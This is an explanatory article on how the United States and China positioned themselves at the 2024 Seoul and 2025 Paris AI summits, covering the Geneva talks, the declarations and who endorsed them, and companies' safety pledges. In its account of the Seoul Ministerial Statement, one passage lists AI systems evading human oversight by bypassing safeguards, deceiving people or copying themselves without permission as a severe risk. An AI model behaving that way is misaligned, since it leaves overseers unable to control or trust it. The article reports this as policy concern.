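# The United States and China at the Seoul and Paris AI Summits, 2024–2025

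## Where did the United States and China stand after the Geneva talks?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United States endorsed every text the governments issued, and China endorsed none. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The Seoul and Paris summits belong to a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and continued in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley statement. On 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit opened, American and Chinese officials held their governments' first meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva.

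### The Geneva talks

The Geneva meeting came out of a summit between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records in one sentence that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records the same agreement but lists the talks under "dialogue and cooperation", beside a working group on narcotics, and does not tie them to risk or safety. It also reports Xi's complaint to Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's legitimate interests.

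Five months passed before the two foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold the talks, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The American side was led by Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his field was relations with Washington rather than technology. Officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office came with him. The American delegation included people from the Commerce Department, which administers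 the controls on chip exports to China. Neither government named a defence ministry among the participants.

Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), called the participants "high-level envoys". Manoj Harjani called them mid-level officials in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Their job titles fit his description better.

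The United States had set low expectations for the talks. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," an American official told reporters beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). The same official ruled out joint research and said that US "technology protection policies", China's main grievance, were not up for negotiation. A month later, China-US Focus's *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) confirmed that the meeting had produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement. That outcome is weak evidence that the two sides quarreled, since the United States had already said it did not want a joint statement.

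### The two readouts

The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each published a readout, a short official summary of the closed-door talks. The ministry posted its version on the social media account of one of its departments, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced the Chinese text with an English translation. Readouts are selective, so these two are better evidence of what each government wanted to publicize than of what its officials spent their time discussing.

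| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in the field of AI |
| Development | AI's benefits for developing and developed countries alike | AI as a support for economic and social development |
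| Making the rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI; no forum named | Global framework and standards with broad consensus; the United Nations as main channel |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The United States objected to how China used AI, while China objected to American limits on what it could obtain. Keaten and Chan noted that the National Security Council's spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible for it. The closest explanation came the day before the talks, when an American official told reporters that China's rapid deployment of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. China's complaint is easier to tie to specific measures. The Commerce Department had restricted sales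 of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023, and Biden had signed an order in August 2023 limiting American investment in Chinese AI.

The United States and China found little common ground at Geneva. The Chinese readout said "both sides" recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, but the American readout had no such statement. Neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons, although the State Department had been pressing China to match an American declaration that only humans would decide on their use. Neither government announced a date for a second round.

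In the line most relevant to the summits, the Chinese readout supported the United Nations as the *zhu qudao*, or "main channel". Geopolitechs translated this loosely as support for the UN "playing a leading role", and the Associated Press report used similar wording. The state broadcaster's English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government put on its own website, is closer to the original: China "advocates the role of the United Nations as the main channel". A leading role could mean that the UN is the most prominent of several bodies at work, whereas a main channel is where the business ought to be done, with other forums allowed but secondary. On that reading, China had not ruled out summits run by Britain or South Korea, but a week before Seoul it had told the Americans, and then the public, that it ranked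 them below the UN.

China had already taken this position in its proposal for international AI rules, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced it at a forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later China's Permanent Representative to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General. Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) could have appeared in a Western policy paper, such as its support for testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control and protecting personal data. Other parts are aimed at Washington, though the document does not name the United States. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and disrupting the AI supply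 chain through "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for sanctions and export controls. The last paragraph calls for a bigger voice for developing countries and supports discussion, within the UN framework, of a new international institution to govern AI.

The United States was still working through the UN in this period. The General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development without a vote in March 2024, and an American official told reporters before the Geneva talks that his government had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text. He also said the two countries were competing to shape the rules while looking for some that everyone could accept. They disagreed about how much of this work should happen outside the UN, among smaller groups of friendly states. At the same briefing, the talks with China were described as "fundamentally different"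 from the United States' closer work with "like-minded partners".

### How a summit text comes about

The summit series has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a policy memo first issued in January 2025, notes that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. A July 2026 follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that the structures were still informal and that hosts still set the agendas.

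The host government drafts a statement and negotiates it with the other governments, mostly before the summit opens. "Sherpas", the personal representatives whom heads of government appoint to prepare such meetings, do much of this work. Each government then decides whether to be listed at the end of the statement, which is all that "signing" it means. Countries can also join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley statement in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

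Endorsing a summit statement creates no legal duty. No parliament ratifies the statement, no court can enforce it, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. An endorsement does lend a government's standing to the host's forum and wording. Withholding one also has few consequences, so a missing name is hard to interpret. The government may object to a phrase or to the forum itself, may have sent a delegation without the authority to agree, or may not have attended.

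That last possibility comes up often because the first two summits each had two sessions with different guest lists. In the ministers' session, cabinet members or their deputies from all the invited countries agreed on a text. In the leaders' session, heads of government or their stand-ins from a much smaller group of countries agreed on a separate text. At Bletchley the ministers met on the first day and the leaders on the second. Seoul reversed the order, with the leaders meeting online on 21 May 2024 and the ministers meeting on 22 May. The small group of leaders was the same as at Bletchley, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. A country outside the leaders' session has no part in agreeing its text, so the ministers' list is a better guide than the leaders' list to whether a country objected to the wording.

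### The starting point at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the ministers' session agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union.

The Declaration concerns frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models able to perform a wide variety of tasks that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is no longer there. The countries agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it, and they named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

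The countries' commitments were modest, and no government promised to test a model or hold one back. They resolved to keep cooperating to identify and understand these risks and "as appropriate act", to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to meet again in 2024. Each country would build its own policies according to risk, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". The countries present, including China, also welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

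China could accept this text without giving anything up. It includes passages on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity and on working through existing international bodies, both close to themes in Xi's initiative of two weeks before. But the Declaration omits the most distinctive parts of that initiative. It does not object to export controls or exclusive groups, and it does not mention a UN institution for AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions the Chinese initiative only as one example among several. So in November 2023 China endorsed the text of a British summit that left out its main demands, even though its preference for the UN was already public. Any account of Seoul that relies on that preference alone must explain this earlier endorsement.

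China's representative was Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. He shared the stage at the opening session with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department had tightened the chip rules two weeks earlier. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Wu's attendance had been in doubt after the former prime minister Liz Truss criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu said in his speech that every nation has the right to develop and use AI, which one analyst took as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

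Observers immediately disagreed about how much the shared endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration was worth. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that people who saw the two countries coming together had missed the larger picture, in which the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that American diplomats commonly complained that China put its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, thought the two countries could cooperate on narrow issues without a general improvement in relations. He pointed to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which Washington and Moscow agreed to while on bad terms. But that treaty was legally binding, while the Bletchley Declaration required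 so little that the two governments could endorse it without cooperating on anything in particular.

The harder work began on the second day, without China. The United States joined nine other countries, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for the leaders' session. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments would work with others that had "aligned interests". Britain used the occasion to launch its AI Safety Institute, the first government-backed organisation set up to test AI models and research their risks.

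Other countries set up their own institutes, which did much of the practical work of the early summits. By January 2025, nine countries, including the United States, had joined with the EU's AI Office in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a member, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* warned that if the summits relied too heavily on the network, China might feel shut out and lose interest in taking part.

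## What did each country endorse at Seoul in May 2024?

Governments agreed on three texts at Seoul, and China could have joined only one of them. The hosts did not invite China to the online session where leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session the next day but did not endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement. A fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was for companies.

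| Outcome | Date (2024) | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Endorsed | No invitation to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same ten and the EU | Endorsed | No invitation to the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, 20 by February 2025 | Nine companies, later 11 | One company, later three |

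South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session, whose guests were the other G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of several international organisations. The day before the summit opened, The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that China was not invited to the leaders' session but had confirmed that a "ranking official" would attend the ministers' session. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the hosts had reused the Bletchley invitation list, so China's exclusion was not a new snub.

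The ministers met in person on 22 May. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the meeting. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists one session on AI safety and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs and disinformation. South Korea had wanted this wider agenda. Critics thought it blurred what had set Bletchley apart from other AI meetings, and CSIS saw some merit in that complaint.

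### The leaders' texts

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces all three government texts and lists who endorsed each. In the Declaration, the leaders of the ten countries and the EU agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals". They supported regulation in proportion to risk and called for interoperable national frameworks, so that a developer who meets one country's rules does not have to start over in another.

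Two passages would have been awkward for China. The leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". They also said they would keep supporting efforts to get developers of advanced AI to put the Hiroshima Process code of conduct into practice. The G7, to which China does not belong, drew up that code in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship.

The leaders welcomed the United Nations General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 and looked forward to a report from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. But they named the UN as one of six forums for further work, along with the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. A week earlier in Geneva, China had asked for the UN to be the main channel.

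The annexed Statement of Intent had the same endorsers and a narrower subject, the science of AI safety. The leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", built around AI safety institutes and similar bodies. They listed steps that members "may" take:

- exchange information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor harms and safety incidents
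- write tests and assemble test data together
- promote research security, which in practice means keeping sensitive work from leaking

The text does not include a timetable or identify the key partners. But CSIS counted it among the summit's substantive results because it turned a British and American idea into a joint project. Japan had launched an institute that February, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. All of them were allies or close partners of the United States.

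### The Ministerial Statement

On 22 May the ministers considered when a frontier model becomes too risky to leave to its developer's judgment. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Under that definition, a model that crossed a threshold could still be fit for release, but its developer would need effective safeguards.

The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. For the conduct of states, they pointed to the existing weapons conventions. The second was a capability or tendency to evade human oversight by bypassing safeguards, deceiving and manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They were less certain about this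 second risk and asked for more empirical data on highly autonomous models.

The ministers also recognised an "increasing role" for governments in promoting credible external evaluations (tests by someone other than the developer) of models built on their territory that could pose severe risks. They did not commit to making these tests compulsory. They planned to share good practice and test data, and to work on common testing guidelines, through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". The rest of the text covers topics such as low-power chips, AI in public services, and training and research with developing countries.

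The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They set no threshold at Seoul and gave no institution the job of drafting one. The publicity made the agreement sound firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that 27 nations were preparing "to set red lines on AI risk."

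The United States, 26 other countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement. China could have joined but did not, although the wording was easier for it to accept than that of the leaders' Declaration. The ministers mentioned neither democratic values nor the Hiroshima Process, cited a UN Security Council resolution, and encouraged developing countries to take part. But they also gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation and did not put the UN in charge of any of it.

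### China's missing name

China attended the ministers' session. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present but not among those that adopted the Statement. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a same-day report from the regulatory news service MLex, said China was present but "is not part of the agreements".

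China is not among the 27 countries named at the start of the ministerial statement. The British and Japanese governments published the same 27 names. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives and companies attended the ministerial session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements", but it is wrong about the ministerial statement. Some reports, including the foundation's, put 28 countries at the ministerial meeting, but 28 is the number of endorsers when the EU is included.

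The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and all of them except China endorsed the Ministerial Statement. Another eight countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, endorsed it without being on the list. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, also did not endorse the Seoul statement, but neither is listed as a participant.

The hosts did not explain China's absence from the list. In its closing press release, the UK government said that China had taken part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that South Korea's presidential office presented China's attendance as an opening for Chinese leaders to join future summits. Neither South Korea's science minister nor its foreign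 minister mentioned China in the closing remarks that appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

Chinese officials said little about the summit in public. On its opening day, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Wang Wenbin, about the Geneva talks. Wang replied that China was ready to "step up exchanges and cooperation on AI" with the United States and did not mention Seoul, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 21, 2024* (2024). The summit does not come up in the ministry's transcripts for 23 and 24 May either. Spokespeople at these briefings mostly answer what reporters ask, and on those days reporters asked about Taiwan, around which China was holding military exercises.

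Yang (2024), in the state-run newspaper China Daily's article *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, named the endorsers of the leaders' Declaration and the one Chinese company that made the safety commitments, but did not mention the Chinese government's position. None of these official statements, Chinese, British or South Korean, gives a reason for China's decision.

China spoke politely of the summit soon afterwards. Premier Li Qiang met the leaders of South Korea and Japan in Seoul on 27 May. In the *Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), the three "note" South Korea's contribution to global governance "by hosting the AI Seoul Summit in May". "Note" is about the mildest verb diplomats use, and complimenting a host commits a government to little, but a government that wanted to disown the summit would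 probably have kept that sentence out.

### The companies' promises

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The only Chinese company was Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier models, at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced, and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

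MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to 20. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, attended the Seoul ministers' session but is not among the 20.

The British hosts emphasized that companies from "the US and China, the world's two biggest AI powers" had signed the same document. But Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed for Zhipu, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he spoke for the Chinese state. The commitments are promises by companies about their own models, although home governments are among the "trusted actors" from whom companies take input, as appropriate, when they set their thresholds. Governments that endorsed the Ministerial Statement acknowledged their own role in setting rules,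 promoting outside tests and working with other governments. Zhipu could not accept that role for the Chinese government, just as OpenAI could not for the US government. Chinese technology companies work under close state supervision, and the government may well have known of Zhipu's decision and allowed it, but allowing a company's pledge is much less than endorsing a summit text.

### What became of the promises

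The ministers' proposals for thresholds were due before the Paris summit in February 2025, but the governments had not agreed on any by then, and the Paris Statement contains none. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers at Paris emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, and saw this as a reason to doubt the future of the companies' commitments as well.

At least twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, and lawmakers have begun to draw on them. Each company decides in its framework what counts as an intolerable risk, although the ministers had hoped that governments would agree on shared thresholds.

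The network of AI safety institutes made more progress. In November 2024, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the San Francisco meeting that launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States initially led the network as its first chair. Members began testing AI models jointly, which was close to what the leaders had described in the Statement of Intent.

The US government moved away from the word "safety" after the change of president in January 2025. In June, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The United States remained a member, and China had still not joined at the start of 2026.

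## Why did China sign in Paris when the United States and the United Kingdom did not?

None of the three governments fully explained its decision. Britain said that the Paris Statement was unclear about how the world should govern AI and avoided hard questions of national security. The United States gave no official reason, though press reports attributed its refusal to the wording on international cooperation. China restated its general policy on AI without saying why it endorsed this text but not the one at Seoul.

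France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS judged that the larger guest list made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investors, who promised its AI sector more than €109 billion.

China's envoy, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, met President Emmanuel Macron on the first day. On the second day, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global standards on AI, and minutes later US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Vance left before European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke. France released the Statement that day without American or British support. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that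 Macron's office said more countries might still sign.

### The Paris Statement

The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", taking account of international frameworks
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs and growth
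- making AI "sustainable for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation, so that governance is better coordinated

The signatories attached few concrete measures to these aims, so China could sign without taking on any specific task. Nine countries had founded a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, open tools and technical help for poorer countries, but neither China nor the United States was among them. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and proposed a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

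The Statement favours open AI models, which outsiders can download and adapt, as long as the models comply with each country's rules. It calls for AI to be "human rights based" and lists human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property among the subjects for "a global reflection". Unlike the Seoul Declaration, it does not mention democratic values. It acknowledges a list of existing initiatives that starts with UN General Assembly resolutions and includes the G7's Hiroshima Process.

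The participants reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised further work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They did not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. By signing, China praised the Seoul summit nine months after declining to endorse the ministers' text there.

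A footnote limits the Statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The last paragraph lists upcoming milestones, including a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual showcase in Shanghai. None of the listed events was to take place in the United States or Britain.

### The drafts

Most of this wording was in place before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) records that EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and on 4 February received what the European Commission called the final version. President Trump took office on 20 January, between the first two of those discussions.

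Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that matches the final text almost word for word. The newsletter doubted that Trump's officials would sign a document with so much emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing would not be in the new administration's interests. He added that if the Americans refused, Britain should "strongly consider also declining to sign".

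The drafts had also become less ambitious. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February that negotiators had again cut back the plans on human rights, job protection, the environment and governance. The drafts he saw gave the UN a prominent place and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a smaller one.

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version circulated to EU governments on 7 February, differs from the final text in one substantive sentence. In the circulated version, the participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance, while in the final text, as in the 30 January draft, they only took note of discussions in international forums. The final text also has two extra footnotes, one naming the nine founders of the public interest platform and the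 other linking the governance talks to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that dates from 2003.

These changes are too small to explain who signed. The passages that press reports later linked to the American refusal were all in the 30 January draft, so the United States had at least ten days to object to them.

### The number of signatories

The final list has 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English list posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) matches the French one in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). Some reports, such as Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), give 58 because they count only the countries.

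The figure of 61 probably comes from an uncorrected list. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the French presidency removed Montenegro and a second mention of Sweden. Another list, issued on 11 February in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries, including the UN, the OECD, several campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. It omits Cambodia and lists Estonia twice, so it has 57 different countries. Adding Montenegro, the duplicate Sweden and the two regional bodies makes 61, which would fit a list drawn up before Cambodia joined.

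CSIS described the 61 signatories as "countries and regional blocs", but other outlets called them all countries. Climate Action got 63 by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to 61 countries. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives both 64 and 60 without explaining the difference. The figure of 64 matches neither of the Élysée's lists.

All 27 members of the European Union signed, making up nearly half of the 58 countries that did. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, like the United States and Britain, had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement but did not sign in Paris.

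### The United States

The American government published no explanation for its decision, as CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) noted the day after the summit. The closest thing to a sourced reason comes from an unnamed official who, according to The Wire, told the Financial Times that the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS wrote that the United States had "reportedly" also objected to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

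American officials had made some of these objections before the summit ended. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentions earlier reports of their unease about phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". A Times report, reposted by Storyfa, says the United States had pushed to remove such language. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because the United States resisted strict regulation. These accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the Americans had trouble with the wording itself.

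Vance's speech is often treated as the American explanation, although he made a general case about AI policy and did not go through the Statement. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the audience, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
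2. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs.

Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He complained about the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and said that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He suspected that large companies asked for safety regulation to protect themselves from competitors. But he still wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI "rather than strangle it".

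Vance spoke about "hostile foreign adversaries", accusing authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He said the administration would block such efforts and protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He also warned other governments about cheap, subsidised technology, from security cameras to 5G equipment. He said partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize its information infrastructure.

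He did not name China, but *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) and AFP both took the passage as a reference to China. This part of the speech continued the Biden administration's position at Geneva and its chip policy.

Vance's speech makes the US refusal unsurprising, but it does not show which passage of the Statement was decisive. Vance mainly criticized new regulation, which the Statement does not commit any government to adopt. The signatories also shared his aims of making AI help workers and preventing a few companies from dominating the market. The reported objection to multilateral wording is more specific, and it clearly matches the Statement's sixth priority and its passage on the UN.

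### The United Kingdom

On 11 February, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman said Britain agreed with much of the Statement but found that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The spokesman also said Britain would sign only what it judged to be in its national interest.

According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States and told reporters that it was not aware of the American reasons for not signing. The day before, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle had told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and "engaging fully with the French".

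Ministers repeated the two reasons for months. Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave them in a written answer on 26 February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In an answer on 7 March, Clark, the minister responsible for AI, added that Britain had "worked hard" on text that would balance opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). She also pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. So the British government was willing to sign a text on a theme that the Americans reportedly disliked.

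Britain did not say which words it had wanted to change. When Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords on 29 April, Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). A letter to another peer in July (Twycross, 2025) repeated the same two reasons almost word for word.

The text supports the complaint about governance. The signatories acknowledged the work of the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20, and asked them to avoid duplication, but did not propose who should do what. The Seoul Declaration, which Britain had endorsed, was no clearer on that point.

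The complaint about security is stronger. The Statement does not mention national security, and its limit to civil uses only partly excuses the omission. A text on civil AI could still have covered criminals or terrorists who misuse it to make weapons, as the Bletchley and Seoul ministers' texts did. Britain's domestic policy was also moving toward security, and days after the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

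### China

China sent a much more senior official to Paris than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing was a vice premier, a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau and Xi Jinping's special representative. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that his portfolio covered industry, information technology and workplace safety, and that he had pressed for wider use of AI in manufacturing while touring Chinese factories.

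During Xi's visit to France in May 2024, two weeks before the Seoul summit, China and France issued a joint statement in which China said it was willing to take part in the French summit. On 7 February 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian presented Zhang's trip as a way of carrying out that understanding. He said China hoped to build consensus and advance the UN's Global Digital Compact, and he invited other countries to the World AI Conference. The Paris Statement mentions both the Compact and the conference.

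Zhang spoke in general terms. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) that he offered to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements" in AI. He cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and called for AI that does good, deeper cooperation on innovation, wider sharing of the benefits and better global governance. Xinhua mentions the signing of the Statement but does not explain why China joined.

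At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 12 February, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China supported open-source AI and wanted to help developing countries build their own capabilities. He also opposed drawing ideological lines and politicising trade and technology "under the pretext of national security". The first two positions closely resemble parts of the Paris Statement. The last is China's standing complaint about American export controls, which the Statement does not address.

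China also used the summit to introduce its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At a side event, the new body launched a six-point initiative on AI safety and inclusive development. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* described the body as "semi-governmental". Its English name varied between sources. MLex called it an association, while Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called it the Chinese AI Safety and Development Network.

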